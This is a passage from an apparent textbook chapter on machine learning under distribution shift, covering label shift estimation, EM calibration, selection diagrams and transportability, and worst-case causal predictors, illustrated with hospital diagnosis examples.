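The share of patients a model flags can also underestimate the disease rate. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia detector trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it flags 5%, and they suspect that the true rate is higher, because a model trained when pneumonia was rare will classify doubtful cases as healthy. Suppose it flags half of patients with pneumonia and 0.05% of healthy patients (invented figures that fit the August rate). The true January rate is then (0.05 − 0.0005)/(0.5 − 0.0005), or 9.9%.

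Besides label shift, the method assumes that every class in the new data also occurs in the training data and that C is invertible. For two classes, C is invertible if the detector flags sick and healthy patients at different rates. The detector can still be biased, inaccurate or badly calibrated. Lipton and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the estimate is *consistent*, meaning it converges to the true value as the labeled training data and the unlabeled new data both grow.

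The training labels make this possible because they show how often each class produces each feature. In the earlier example, the learner had to guess how often sick and healthy patients cough, so two very different disease rates both fit a 17% rate of charted coughs. In general, the new class frequencies are *identifiable* (the data and the assumptions fix them uniquely) if no class's distribution P(X|y) is a weighted combination of the others. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) states this condition as linear independence. Suppose a dataset labels lung infections "viral", "bacterial" or "unspecified", and the unspecified cases are an even mix of the other two. A hospital with 100 unspecified cases then produces the same mix of X-rays as one with 50 viral and 50 bacterial cases, so a learner can't distinguish the two hospitals from unlabeled images.

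If a new disease is missing from the training data, the equations have no column for it and assign its patients to the old diseases. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) estimates class shares, with confidence intervals, when new classes may appear. In its simulations the estimates were consistent, while those of an earlier method, PULSE, were biased. The result depends on an additional statistical model that connects the classes.

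### Small samples

With 1,000 unlabeled patients, the standard error of the 27% is 1.4 percentage points. Dividing by 0.7, the gap between the detector's two rates, gives a standard error of 2 points for the disease rate. A weak detector that flags 55% of sick and 45% of healthy patients has a gap of only 0.1, so the standard error is nearly 16 points and the estimate is nearly useless. Both standard errors for the disease rate are too low because they treat the detector's error rates as known. With many classes, an estimated confusion matrix can be so close to non-invertible that small errors in the counts produce very large or even negative weights.

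Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, reduce this instability by pulling the estimate toward no change. They write θ = w − 1 for the amount of shift and b for the difference between the new and old shares of each prediction. They then choose the θ that minimizes

‖Cθ − b‖ + Δ‖θ‖

where Δ reflects how uncertain C is. The first term measures how badly θ fits the data, and the second penalizes large shifts. Finally they set w = 1 + λθ, where λ is between 0 and 1. In the example θ is −0.8 for sick patients and 0.8 for healthy ones, ignoring the penalty, so λ = 0.5 would give a disease rate of 30%, halfway between 50% and 10%.

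The method still needs an invertible confusion matrix. It is consistent under the same assumptions as plain inversion if Δ shrinks and λ goes to 1 as data accumulate. Its advantage is that the error bound holds without a minimum sample size. In image tests with few new examples, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues found that partially applying the weights improved accuracy by at least 10% over applying them fully or not at all.

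A hospital could also estimate the range of weights compatible with its data, instead of shrinking a single estimate. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) constructs valid finite-sample confidence regions for the weights. If the region includes a weight of 1 for every class, the data don't yet show that the disease rate has changed.

### Using the scores as well as the decisions

If a detector outputs probabilities, they provide more information than its flags. Saerens and colleagues used these probabilities to estimate the disease rate with *expectation-maximization* (EM). The first guess is the training rate of 50%. EM then alternates between correcting each new patient's probability using the current guess and averaging the corrected probabilities to get the next guess.

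The detector's flags alone are enough to illustrate this. On the training data, a flagged patient is sick with probability 0.45/0.55, or 82%, and an unflagged one with probability 0.05/0.45, or 11%. At the new hospital, 27% of patients are flagged, so the average probability is 30%. Correcting the probabilities for a rate of 30% lowers the average to 22%, and further rounds give 17% and 15%. The estimates converge to 10%. At that rate, the probabilities are 33% for flagged patients and 1.4% for the rest, which average to 10%, so another round doesn't change the estimate.

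Each round increases the likelihood of the new data. Up to a constant, its logarithm is

Σᵢ log( w₁ P(1|xᵢ) + w₀ P(0|xᵢ) )

where the sum runs over the new patients. Saerens and colleagues warned that EM might get stuck at a local maximum. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, later proved that the function is concave, so there are no inferior peaks to get stuck on.

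In the original experiment, Saerens and colleagues trained a small neural network on 500 artificial examples from each of two classes. When the first class made up 10% of the new data, EM estimated 14.7% and the confusion matrix method gave 18.1%. Correcting with the EM estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% possible with the true rate. Both estimates were too close to 50%, probably because the network was too confident and the researchers measured its errors on its training data, where it made fewer mistakes than on new data.

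Overconfident scores bias EM because it treats them as correct probabilities. Suppose the detector outputs 95% for flagged patients and 5% for the others, instead of the correct 82% and 11%. EM then estimates a disease rate of 24% rather than 10%, because it underestimates the number of false alarms. The confusion matrix method still gives 10%, since it uses measured error rates.

Alexandari and colleagues therefore calibrate the network first, using held-out labeled data. The standard method, temperature scaling, divides all the network's raw scores by one constant. This left some classes with predicted probabilities that were too high on average, so they also add a separate constant to each class's score. EM also needs the old class frequencies as an input, and they use the average calibrated prediction on held-out data instead of the label frequencies. This way, EM estimates no shift when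 there is none, even if the calibration is slightly off.

The table gives their median squared error in the estimated weights for two sets of photographs, one with 10 classes and one with 100. They drew the new class frequencies at random, using the setting that produced the most extreme shifts.

| Method | 10 classes, uncalibrated | 10 classes, calibrated | 100 classes, uncalibrated | 100 classes, calibrated |
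|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 0.0080 | 0.0002 | 1.72 | 0.12 |
| Confusion matrix | 0.0009 | 0.0010 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Regularized confusion matrix | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

EM was the best of the three methods with calibration and the worst without it, except that the regularized method had a slightly lower error than calibrated EM (0.073 against 0.088) for the mildest shifts with 100 classes and the most data. In a test on photographs of the retina, Alexandari and colleagues reduced the share of healthy eyes from 73% to 50%. EM improved accuracy by 4.6 points with their calibration and 2.2 points without it.

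Garg and colleagues explained the pattern by proving that maximum likelihood is consistent if the classifier is calibrated on the training distribution and the confusion matrix computed from its probabilities is invertible. The error has two parts. One shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of new examples. The other depends on how badly calibrated the classifier is, and unlabeled data can't reduce it.

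Garg and colleagues also tested why calibrated scores do better. The confusion matrix treats scores of 0.51 and 0.99 alike if both lead to a flag. When they gave maximum likelihood only this coarse information, it did about as well as black box shift estimation, so the advantage came from the finer scores. All of these methods still need a reasonably good classifier, an assumption that *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) says later papers rarely mention.

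Once we have the weights, we can correct the model's outputs or retrain it with each example weighted by w(y), as Lipton and colleagues do. Unlike the weights for covariate shift, these depend on the label, so they change even a flexible model's predictions. But Alexandari and colleagues avoided retraining, partly because other researchers had found importance weights less effective than expected in deep networks. Correcting the outputs also takes much less computation.

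### When the error rates change too

Now suppose the new hospital uses a different scanner that raises the detector's false positive rate from 0.2 to 0.3. The disease rate is still 10%, but the detector flags 0.09 + 0.27 = 36% of patients. The confusion matrix method, which assumes the old error rates, gives an estimate of (0.36 − 0.2)/0.7, or about 23%. Collecting more unlabeled patients would reduce the estimate's variance but not this error.

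Any flag rate between 20% and 90% is consistent with some disease rate, so a flag rate in that range can't show that the label shift assumption is wrong. A flag rate outside that range gives an impossible estimate. For example, if the false positive rate fell to 0.1, the detector would flag 18% of patients and the estimated disease rate would be −3%. The scores allow a better check, because under label shift their distribution at the new hospital must be a mixture of the training distributions for sick and healthy patients. But a new scanner can produce a distribution of scores that looks like such a mixture.

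Tests for label shift have the same weakness. Lipton and colleagues compare the old and new distributions of predictions, and Saerens and colleagues test whether the new class frequencies fit the data significantly better than the old ones. Both tests assume that P(X|Y) hasn't changed. If the disease rate stayed at 50% and only the false positive rate rose to 0.3, the detector would flag 60% of patients instead of 55%. With enough patients, either test would wrongly indicate a change in the disease rate.

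A faulty correction can still be better than none. With the new scanner, a flagged patient has a 25% chance of being sick. The original model estimates 82%, and the correction based on a 23% disease rate lowers this to 57%. The correction helps because the disease rate actually fell a lot, unlike at the hospitals with the charted coughs.

*RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) studies *relaxed label shift*, in which P(Y) can change freely while P(X|Y) changes to a limited extent. It notes that even a change in how common a disease is can violate the strict assumption that P(X|Y) stays fixed. During the COVID-19 epidemic, the share of positive tests changed along with treatments, the ages of those infected and the virus itself.

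Their benchmark uses 14 datasets of images, text and tables, whose domains differ naturally, such as by hospital, year or state. They resampled the data from each new domain to vary the class frequencies, which gave 560 pairs of training and test distributions. They trained more than 30,000 models to compare 13 popular methods that adapt a classifier using unlabeled data from the new domain. These methods often beat ordinary training when class frequencies changed little, but most did worse than a model trained without data from the new domain when the frequencies changed a lot.

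One family of methods trains a network so that its internal features have the same distribution in both domains. This can fail when the label frequencies differ. Suppose half the patients are sick in training and 10% are sick at the new hospital. A network that is perfect on the training data flags half of the training patients as sick. If the features match, it also flags half of the new patients, so at least 40% of its predictions at the new hospital are wrong.

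Garg and colleagues added two simple corrections. During training, they balanced the classes in both domains, using the model's predictions in place of the missing labels. After training, they estimated the new class frequencies with the methods above and adjusted the model's outputs. These corrections often improved accuracy by 2 to 10 points under large shifts and changed it by less than half a point when class frequencies stayed the same. No method was best in every case, but for text, ordinary training followed by the output adjustment was best overall.

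So label shift estimators are useful even when their assumption is only roughly true, at least in this benchmark. But the resampling changed only the class frequencies, whereas in an epidemic other things change at the same time. There is also no good theory of how large the errors in the estimates are, which Garg and colleagues list as an open problem. Lecestre (2025) provides some theory in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, constructing robust estimators and finding that they coincide with maximum likelihood.

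A few labels from the new environment can resolve ambiguities that would remain even with unlimited unlabeled data. If doctors at the hospital with the new scanner check 200 random patients, they should find about 20 sick and 180 healthy, and the estimated disease rate will have a standard error of about 2 percentage points. A false positive rate near 30% among the healthy patients would also be unlikely to occur by chance if the true rate were still 20%. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the more general point that if the joint distribution can change in any way, training labels and unlabeled new inputs don't determine how a classifier's scores are distributed within each true class, but a labeled sample from the new environment does. The number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so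 halving the error takes about four times as many labels.

### Rates that keep changing

The methods so far treat the new data as one batch with one set of class frequencies. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) points out that most methods do this, although examples often arrive one at a time while the frequencies drift.

When label frequencies drift, using more past data reduces sampling error but makes the estimate more out of date. Suppose a clinic sees 100 patients a week and the disease rate rises by 1 point a week. An estimate from the last 1,000 patients has a standard error of about 2 points, but those patients were seen about five weeks ago on average, so the estimate is 5 points too low. An estimate from the last 200 patients is only 1 point too low but has a standard error of about 4.5 points.

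*Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) describes earlier online methods that use gradient descent or the history of past estimates. Its own Bayesian method represents beliefs about the class frequencies with a Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution over sets of proportions) and updates them as data arrive. Earlier beliefs then stabilize the estimate when there are few recent patients. However, the method still needs P(X|Y) to stay stable, and scanners and treatments have more time to change when a system runs for years.

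### When the label's link to another attribute changes

Class frequencies can stay the same while the relation between the class and another attribute changes. Suppose half of all patients are sick at each of two hospitals. At the first, 95% of the sick and 5% of the healthy are men, while at the second these percentages are reversed. A detector that labels every man sick and every woman healthy is right 95% of the time at the first hospital and 5% at the second. It flags half the patients at both, so label shift methods correctly estimate that the disease rate hasn't changed and leave the detector as it is.

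Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, solve this by expanding the label. Let Z be the *nuisance attribute*, here the patient's sex. Their graph is

Y ← U → Z,  Y → X ← Z

where U is a hidden common cause, such as the hospital's location. When U changes, so does the joint frequency P(Y,Z), and P(X|Y) usually changes with it. But P(X|Y,Z) stays the same, so this is ordinary label shift if we treat the pair (Y,Z) as the label.

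The classifier therefore predicts four combinations, such as "sick man". After calibration, EM estimates how common each one is in the new data, and the correction is

P*(y,z|x) ∝ P(y,z|x) × P*(y,z)/P(y,z)

Adding the results for men and women gives the probability of disease. Sun and colleagues also adjust the training loss so that the network can't lower it by using the correlation between Y and Z. Otherwise the network might learn to recognize men but learn little about the disease, and its output would contain too little information about the disease for the correction to work.

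This differs from making a predictor invariant to Z, as Veitch and colleagues do. Suppose the appearance of a man's lungs is three times as likely among sick patients as among healthy ones, whatever their sex. An invariant predictor gives a 75% probability of disease at both hospitals. The adapted predictor also uses the patient's sex, and gives 98% at the first hospital and 14% at the second. If sex and disease were unrelated at a third hospital, the adapted predictor would also give 75% there.

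Experiments with colored digits and chest X-rays fit this reasoning. In the X-ray experiment, Sun and colleagues predicted pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) after making it strongly correlated with sex in the training data. They then varied the correlation across 21 test distributions. The ordinary classifier got steadily worse as the correlation moved away from its training value, while the invariant ones stayed about the same. The adapted classifier outperformed the invariant ones except where the correlation was close to zero and sex did not help predict the disease. Sex was easier to detect than the disease, with an AUC of 0.973 against 0.861.

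Results varied more across four standard benchmarks. On Waterbirds, which shows birds against land or water backgrounds, average accuracy was 95.2% for the adapted classifier and 93.2% for ordinary training. On two others, the frequencies and the results hardly changed. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments, ordinary training was more accurate, at 88.0% compared with 85.0% for the adapted classifier. Sun and colleagues suggest that the classifier from ordinary training had specialized in the largest group, which was even larger in the test data.

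The method requires labels for Z in the training data, although it did well in preliminary tests with up to 90% of those labels missing. It doesn't need Z for the new patients, but a hospital that records Z for them can estimate the disease rate within each group. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) studies a closely related setting, in which P(Y|Z) changes for some recorded features Z but the distribution of the other features given Y and Z stays the same.

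Adding more attributes makes a stable P(X|Y,Z) more plausible but harder to estimate. Ten yes-or-no attributes and a yes-or-no label already make 2,048 combinations. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that using an attribute such as sex to predict the label may also be forbidden in some settings. The method would not have helped the pneumonia detector in Indiana, because the nuisance attribute was the hospital itself, and reweighting patients from Mount Sinai and NIH cannot represent a hospital absent from the training data.

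## Selection diagrams and what transfers between populations

The corrections for covariate shift and label shift each apply to one small graph. Real problems often involve more variables, several differences between populations, and different kinds of data from each population. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) treat the general case in *External Validity*, starting with treatment effects rather than predictions. In their main example, researchers in Los Angeles have run a randomized trial, and the task is to estimate how well the treatment would work in New York. New York has only patient records, and New Yorkers who choose the treatment may differ from those who don't.

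### Marking the mechanisms that may differ

A *selection diagram* is a causal graph shared by both populations, with an S node added for each variable whose mechanism might differ between them and an arrow from that node into the variable. The node H in the earlier hospital graphs worked the same way. The arrows point out of S here, whereas they pointed into S in the graphs of biased samples. An arrow from S allows the two mechanisms to differ but doesn't require it, so the diagram's main assumption is that any variable without such an arrow has the same mechanism in both populations.

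Moving from Los Angeles to New York then amounts to setting S to a new value s*. With a star for New York, the effect of treatment X on outcome Y is

P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s*)

The effect in New York is *transportable* if the experimental results from Los Angeles and the observational distributions in both cities uniquely determine it in every model that fits the diagram.

To find out whether a causal relation is transportable, Pearl and Bareinboim use the *do-calculus*, three rules that Pearl published in 1995 for rewriting expressions that contain *do*. Each rule applies if Y and Z are independent given X and W in a graph with certain arrows deleted.

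- Drop an observation: P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w), after deleting the arrows into X.
- Replace an action with an observation: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w), after deleting the arrows into X and out of Z.
- Drop an action: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w), after deleting the arrows into X and into those Z variables that don't affect W.

The effect is transportable if these rules can turn P(y | do(x), s*) into an expression where S appears only in terms without a do. The Los Angeles trial supplies the terms without S, and New York's records supply the terms with S. The rules are usually used to remove every do, but here they only need to separate do from S (Pearl, 2012, *The Do-Calculus Revisited*).

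An arrow from S to the treatment itself never matters. New Yorkers may be more eager than Angelenos to take the treatment, but a randomized trial assigns it regardless of preference.

### Age, language and cholesterol

If a variable Z has a different distribution in New York, the correct way to adjust the trial's results depends on what Z is.

Let Z be age, which affects both who seeks treatment and who recovers:

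S → Z,  Z → X,  Z → Y,  X → Y

We split the effect by age and apply the rules:

P(y | do(x), s*) = Σ P(y | do(x), z, s*) P(z | do(x), s*)
= Σ P(y | do(x), z) P(z | s*)
= Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

S disappears from the first factor because its only path to Y runs through age once the arrows into X are deleted. The do disappears from the second factor because treatment doesn't change anyone's age. In a made-up example, treated patients recover with probability 0.7 if they are young and 0.4 if they are old. Los Angeles is 70% young, so the recovery rate under treatment in its trial is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.61. New York is 40% young, so the predicted rate there is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.52.

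Demographers have used this kind of reweighting for over a century, but it can go wrong. Let Z be language proficiency, which depends on age but affects neither treatment nor recovery, and suppose that neither city recorded age:

S → Z ← age,  age → X,  age → Y,  X → Y

The cities have the same mix of ages, but New Yorkers become proficient younger. Z is a collider between S and age, so it blocks the path from S to Y as long as we don't condition on it. The rule for dropping an observation then removes S immediately:

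P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x))

The result from Los Angeles applies unchanged to New York, and adjusting it for language would introduce an error. Suppose that in both cities 70% of people are young and 80% of old people are proficient, while 20% of young people are proficient in Los Angeles and 60% in New York. Proficient people who are treated recover with probability 0.51 in Los Angeles and 0.59 in New York, because a larger share of proficient New Yorkers are young. Reweighting the Los Angeles results by language gives a recovery probability of 0.57 for New York, but the true probability is 0.61 in both cities.

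Finally, let X be a drug and Z the patient's cholesterol, which the drug affects. The drug also acts on the outcome directly, and a hidden confounder U affects both who takes it and who recovers:

S → Z,  X → Z → Y,  X → Y,  X ← U → Y

Splitting the effect by cholesterol gives

P(y | do(x), s*) = Σ P(y | do(x), z, s*) P(z | do(x), s*)
= Σ P(y | do(x), z) P(z | x, s*)
= Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | x)

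S again drops out of the first factor. In the second, an observation can replace the action because nothing confounds the drug with cholesterol. The weights therefore come from New Yorkers who take the drug, not from all New Yorkers. If treated patients recover with probability 0.8 when their cholesterol is low and 0.5 when it is high, and 60% of treated patients in Los Angeles have low cholesterol, the recovery rate in the trial is 0.68. If only 30% of New Yorkers on the drug have low cholesterol, the predicted rate for New York is 0.59.

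The two populations can also be the same city at different times. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a trial that establishes cholesterol as a convenient stand-in for heart disease. Manufacturers then rush to sell other products that lower cholesterol, and this changes how it responds to the original drug.

In the age and language examples, records of X, Y and Z can't show which formula is correct, because any distribution over these variables that fits the language diagram also fits the age diagram. Choosing the formula requires knowing whether Z is a person's age or their language proficiency.

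### An experiment that doesn't help

Now suppose that the outcome's own mechanism may differ:

X → Y ← S

New York can answer the question without the trial, because P*(y | do(x)) = P*(y | x) when nothing confounds X and Y. But if a hidden confounder U affects both, neither the trial nor the records are enough. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, prove this with two models that agree on all the available data. In both, U is a fair coin and people take the drug exactly when U = 1. Write X ⊕ U for a quantity that is 1 if X and U differ and 0 if they match. The outcome (1 for recovery) is

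Los Angeles, both models: Y := X ⊕ U
New York, model 1: Y := 1 − (X ⊕ U)
New York, model 2: Y := 1

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, own choice | Nobody recovers | Nobody recovers |
| Los Angeles, trial | Half recover | Half recover |
| New York, own choice | Everyone recovers | Everyone recovers |
| New York, if everyone had to take the drug | Half recover | Everyone recovers |

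The models differ only in the last row, which is the quantity needed for New York. No amount of data of the kinds in the other rows can distinguish between them.

The same problem arises without an arrow from S to the outcome if the drug acts through cholesterol, S points to cholesterol, and a hidden confounder affects both drug use and cholesterol.

### What completeness guarantees

Bareinboim and Pearl also give an algorithm, sID, that finds a transport formula whenever one exists. It splits the effect into factors, one for each group of variables that hidden confounders link together. For each factor, it checks whether the experiment's result carries over directly or whether the target's own records determine it. If neither holds for some factor, sID stops and returns the part of the diagram responsible for the failure, which always contains a pattern they call an *s-hedge*. They prove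 that two models like the ones above exist whenever an s-hedge is present.

The algorithm is therefore *complete*, meaning that if it fails, no other statistical method will succeed with the same diagram and the same kinds of data, however many patients there are. The do-calculus is also complete for this problem, so if its rules can't transport an effect, the effect is not transportable.

Further assumptions can still make the effect transportable. The theory allows any variable to change how strongly any other acts, which Pearl and Bareinboim describe as a worst-case analysis. An analyst who assumes that effects add up can sometimes transport more. Completeness also does not guarantee that the diagram is correct, or that a formula will give precise estimates from a small trial.

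When transport is possible, the formula also shows what to measure. For one diagram with five variables besides treatment and outcome, Pearl and Bareinboim derive

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) Σ_w P*(z | w) Σ_t P(w | do(x), t) P*(t)

New York has to record only T, W and Z, and nobody in either city needs to measure the remaining two variables.

The same reasoning applies to collections of studies. Pearl complains that standard meta-analysis takes weighted averages of unlike studies, "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas". He proposes using only the parts of each study that it shares with the target. For example, a study whose patients have a different mix of ages from the target population can still improve the estimate of how people of each age respond, even though it can't supply the overall effect.

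### Transporting a prediction

A predictor needs P*(y|x), which contains no do-operator and could be estimated from labeled New York patients alone, given enough of them. The old data may reduce how much new data is needed. Pearl and Bareinboim (2011), in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations*, call a statistical relation *observationally transportable* over a set of variables if the old data, the diagrams and new measurements of only those variables determine it.

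Their example is a classifier for a place where labels are expensive. A simplified version uses smoking R, disease Y and a charted cough X:

S → R → Y → X

Only smoking habits differ, so

P*(x, y) = P(x|y) Σ_r P(y|r) P*(r)

The new hospital needs to know what share of its patients smoke, but it doesn't need data on diagnoses or coughs. Suppose that 30% of smokers and 5% of nonsmokers have the disease, and that nurses record a cough for 80% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it. If the share of smokers rises from 20% to 50%, the disease rate rises from 10% to 17.5%, and the probability of disease given a recorded cough rises from 47% to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.0825), or 63%.

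Under covariate shift, no new measurement is necessary, because P(Y|X) carries over unchanged.

Pearl and Bareinboim compare their approach with domain adaptation, the branch of machine learning that adapts a predictor using data from both environments. Domain adaptation has to use the data to learn how the environments differ, while their approach assumes that someone has already marked the differences in a causal diagram. They argue that even a purely statistical task needs such a diagram, because one can't tell from the two distributions alone which mechanism changed.

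### Bounding the error instead

Data can limit the range of possible answers even if they don't determine an exact one. In the example with the two models, half of New Yorkers chose the drug, and all of them recovered. These people would also have recovered if someone had made them take it. Anywhere from none to all of the other half might recover on the drug. The recovery rate if everyone took it is therefore between 0.5 and 1, and the two models give the two ends of that range.

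*On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) calls an effect *partially transportable* if the data and the diagram limit it to an interval narrower than 0 to 1. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) finds such intervals by splitting the effect into factors, using the exact value of each factor that some source supplies, and bounding the rest.

In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) apply the idea to a classifier's risk in an environment with no available data. They look for the highest risk the classifier could have in any target environment compatible with the diagram and the training data.

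One of their tests shows how this works. The images are handwritten digits colored red or green, and the label says whether the digit is at least 5. The diagram allows only the choice of color to change, so for a classifier h

risk*(h) = Σ_y P(y) Σ_c P*(c|y) error(c, y)

where error(c, y) is its error rate on images with color c and label y. Everything except P*(c|y) comes from the training data. The worst target environment gives each label whichever color the classifier handles worse. A classifier that looks only at color can then be wrong every time.

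Hidden confounders make the search harder, because they could take any form. But if X and Y are both yes-or-no variables, all that matters about the confounder is the value it gives X and how it makes Y respond to X. There are four possible responses: Y is always 0, always 1, the same as X, or the opposite of X. Two values of X and four responses make eight combinations, so eight probabilities describe each environment completely. The search maximizes the risk over these probabilities, subject to two constraints. The probabilities for each training environment must reproduce its data, and mechanisms without an arrow from S must match across environments. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that the resulting bound is *tight*, meaning that no smaller bound would be valid.

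The number of possible responses grows very quickly as variables gain more parents. For larger problems, the Neural-TR algorithm therefore uses a neural network for each mechanism, with the same weights wherever two environments share that mechanism according to the diagram. It trains these networks to fit the training data while maximizing the classifier's risk in the target.

A second algorithm, Causal Robust Optimization (CRO), uses this search to train a classifier. It finds the worst environment for the current classifier, generates a dataset from it, and retrains the classifier to do as well as possible on the worst of the datasets generated so far. It repeats these steps until new environments are barely worse than the old ones. On the digits, the first generated dataset paired green with label 1, so the retrained classifier relied on color. The next dataset reversed the pairing, and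 after that the classifier had to rely on the digit itself.

Color agreed with the label in 90% of images in one training environment and 80% in the other. The table gives the worst-case error that Neural-TR found for each classifier.

| Classifier | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.95 |
| Training for the worst of the two training environments | 0.90 |
| Invariant risk minimization (Arjovsky and colleagues) | 0.65 |
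| Random guessing | 0.50 |
| Trained on grayscale images | 0.25 |
| CRO | about 0.25 |

Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because only CRO received the diagram. The diagram shows that color is the unreliable part of the image, and anyone who knows that can do just as well by converting the pictures to grayscale.

The best predictor is less obvious in a simulated example with 12 features. Ten features are causes of the target Y, W shares a hidden cause with Y, and Z is an effect that copies Y 90% of the time and W otherwise. The mechanisms for the causes and for W may change between populations. A classifier that used the causes and W was wrong 1% and 4% of the time in the two training environments, but 90% of the time in the worst target population that Neural-TR found. Using the causes alone gave an error of 20% everywhere. The best rule, which CRO found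 by itself, was to predict that Y equals Z, because the diagram guarantees that the mechanism for Z is stable even though Z is an effect.

The reported worst-case error for that rule is 5%, which appears too low. Z copies W 10% of the time, and the diagram permits an environment where W nearly always disagrees with Y, so the error can approach 10%. The theorem applies to the true maximum, but a gradient search can stop before reaching it, which makes the classifier look safer than it is.

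All of these experiments used simulated data or artificially colored digits, so the correct diagram was known. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) adds a few labeled examples from the target. In its example with a hidden confounder, when target labels were scarce, a predictor based only on the bounds did better than one trained only on those labels. The gap closed as labels were added.

### Who draws the diagram?

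The analyst has to supply the selection diagram. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that this takes more knowledge than drawing an ordinary causal graph, since the analyst must also know where two populations might differ. Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement restricts their method to a narrow class of problems, and that images and text are hard to describe in such graphs. Learning the diagram from data also has limits.

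Pearl and Bareinboim reply that nobody can generalize without such assumptions, and that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". The corrections for covariate shift and label shift each assume a particular diagram. Even using an old model at a new hospital without correction assumes that P(Y|X) is the same there.

This reply shows that refusing to draw a diagram doesn't avoid the problem, but it doesn't show that anyone can draw the right one. The label shift correction for the charted coughs relied on a wrong diagram, and the error wasn't visible in the calculation. An unnecessary arrow from S may leave the analyst without a formula or widen a bound, but a missing arrow is worse because it can make the answer wrong. It therefore seems safer to start with an arrow from S into every variable and delete an arrow only when someone can defend the deletion.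 Few deletions would be easy to defend for the hospitals in the pneumonia study, where both the patients and the equipment differed. If no deletion can be defended, the old data don't help and the new hospital has to rely on its own.

The arrows also don't show how large a difference is. A slightly newer scanner gets the same arrow as a different imaging technique, so the worst case may be far worse than anything the hospital will encounter. Jalaldoust and colleagues cite work by Kostin, Gnecco and Yang in which experts specify how large each change can be, though only for linear models.

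## Why direct causes give the best worst-case predictor, and what that costs

When nobody knows what the next environment will be like, one cautious policy is to choose the predictor whose largest possible error is smallest. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) prove in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* that, under some strong assumptions, no predictor has a lower worst-case error than the one that uses only the direct causes of the target. However, this predictor gives up accuracy in environments that resemble the training data, and the loss can be large.

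### The argument, premise by premise

If the data record every direct cause of Y, conditioning on all of them gives Y's own mechanism, P(Y|causes). An unrecorded cause that is independent of the recorded ones only adds noise. But if an unrecorded cause also affects a recorded one, it is a hidden confounder, and P(Y|recorded causes) can change, as in the example of dust at work.

Suppose also that Y's mechanism is the same in every environment, including the new one. Then the causal predictor E(Y|causes), the average of Y given its causes, is the same function everywhere, so a learner can estimate it in training and use it unchanged. A new definition of sepsis would violate this assumption.

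The remaining premise is that interventions on the other variables may be arbitrarily strong. In the environment where the causal predictor has its largest error, a strong enough intervention can leave the joint distribution of the causes and Y unchanged but replace all the other features with random values independent of both. The causal predictor ignores those features, so its error stays the same. For any fixed set of random values, a predictor that uses them is a function of the causes alone, and no such function has a lower expected squared error than E(Y|causes). Every other predictor's error in the new environment is therefore at least as large as the causal predictor's worst-case error.

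We can use data from several environments to test whether P(Y|causes) has been stable so far, but not whether it will be stable in the next environment.

### How strong the shift has to be

A small example shows what the causal predictor gives up. Let X₁ be exposure to smoke, Y the severity of a lung disease and X₂ a cough score:

X₁ := N₁
Y := X₁ + N_Y
X₂ := cY + N₂

The noise terms are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The number c depends on how a hospital scores coughs, and c = 1 in training.

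In training, X₁ and X₂ each differ from Y by independent noise of variance 1. The best predictor is their average, (X₁ + X₂)/2, with a mean squared error of 0.5. Using X₁ alone gives an error of 1, whatever c is. When c changes, the error of the average becomes

[(1 − c)² + (2 − c)² + 1] / 4

This error is 1.5 at c = 0 and 3.5 at c = −1, and it grows without limit as c moves further away, but it stays below 1 for every c between about 0.38 and 2.62. The predictor that uses the unstable symptom would therefore still beat the causal one if a hospital halved its cough scores or more than doubled them.

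The causal predictor has the lowest worst-case error whenever c can be 0, because X₂ is pure noise when c = 0 and no predictor can have an error below 1. If c can't fall to 0, a predictor that also gives X₂ some weight does better. For example, the best predictor for c = 0.5 is 0.8X₁ + 0.4X₂. Its error is 0.8 at c = 0.5 and no higher for any c between 0.5 and 2.5, so it has the lowest worst-case error if c always stays in that range.

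| c | X₁ alone | (X₁ + X₂)/2 | 0.8X₁ + 0.4X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.48 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.8 |
| 1 (training) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

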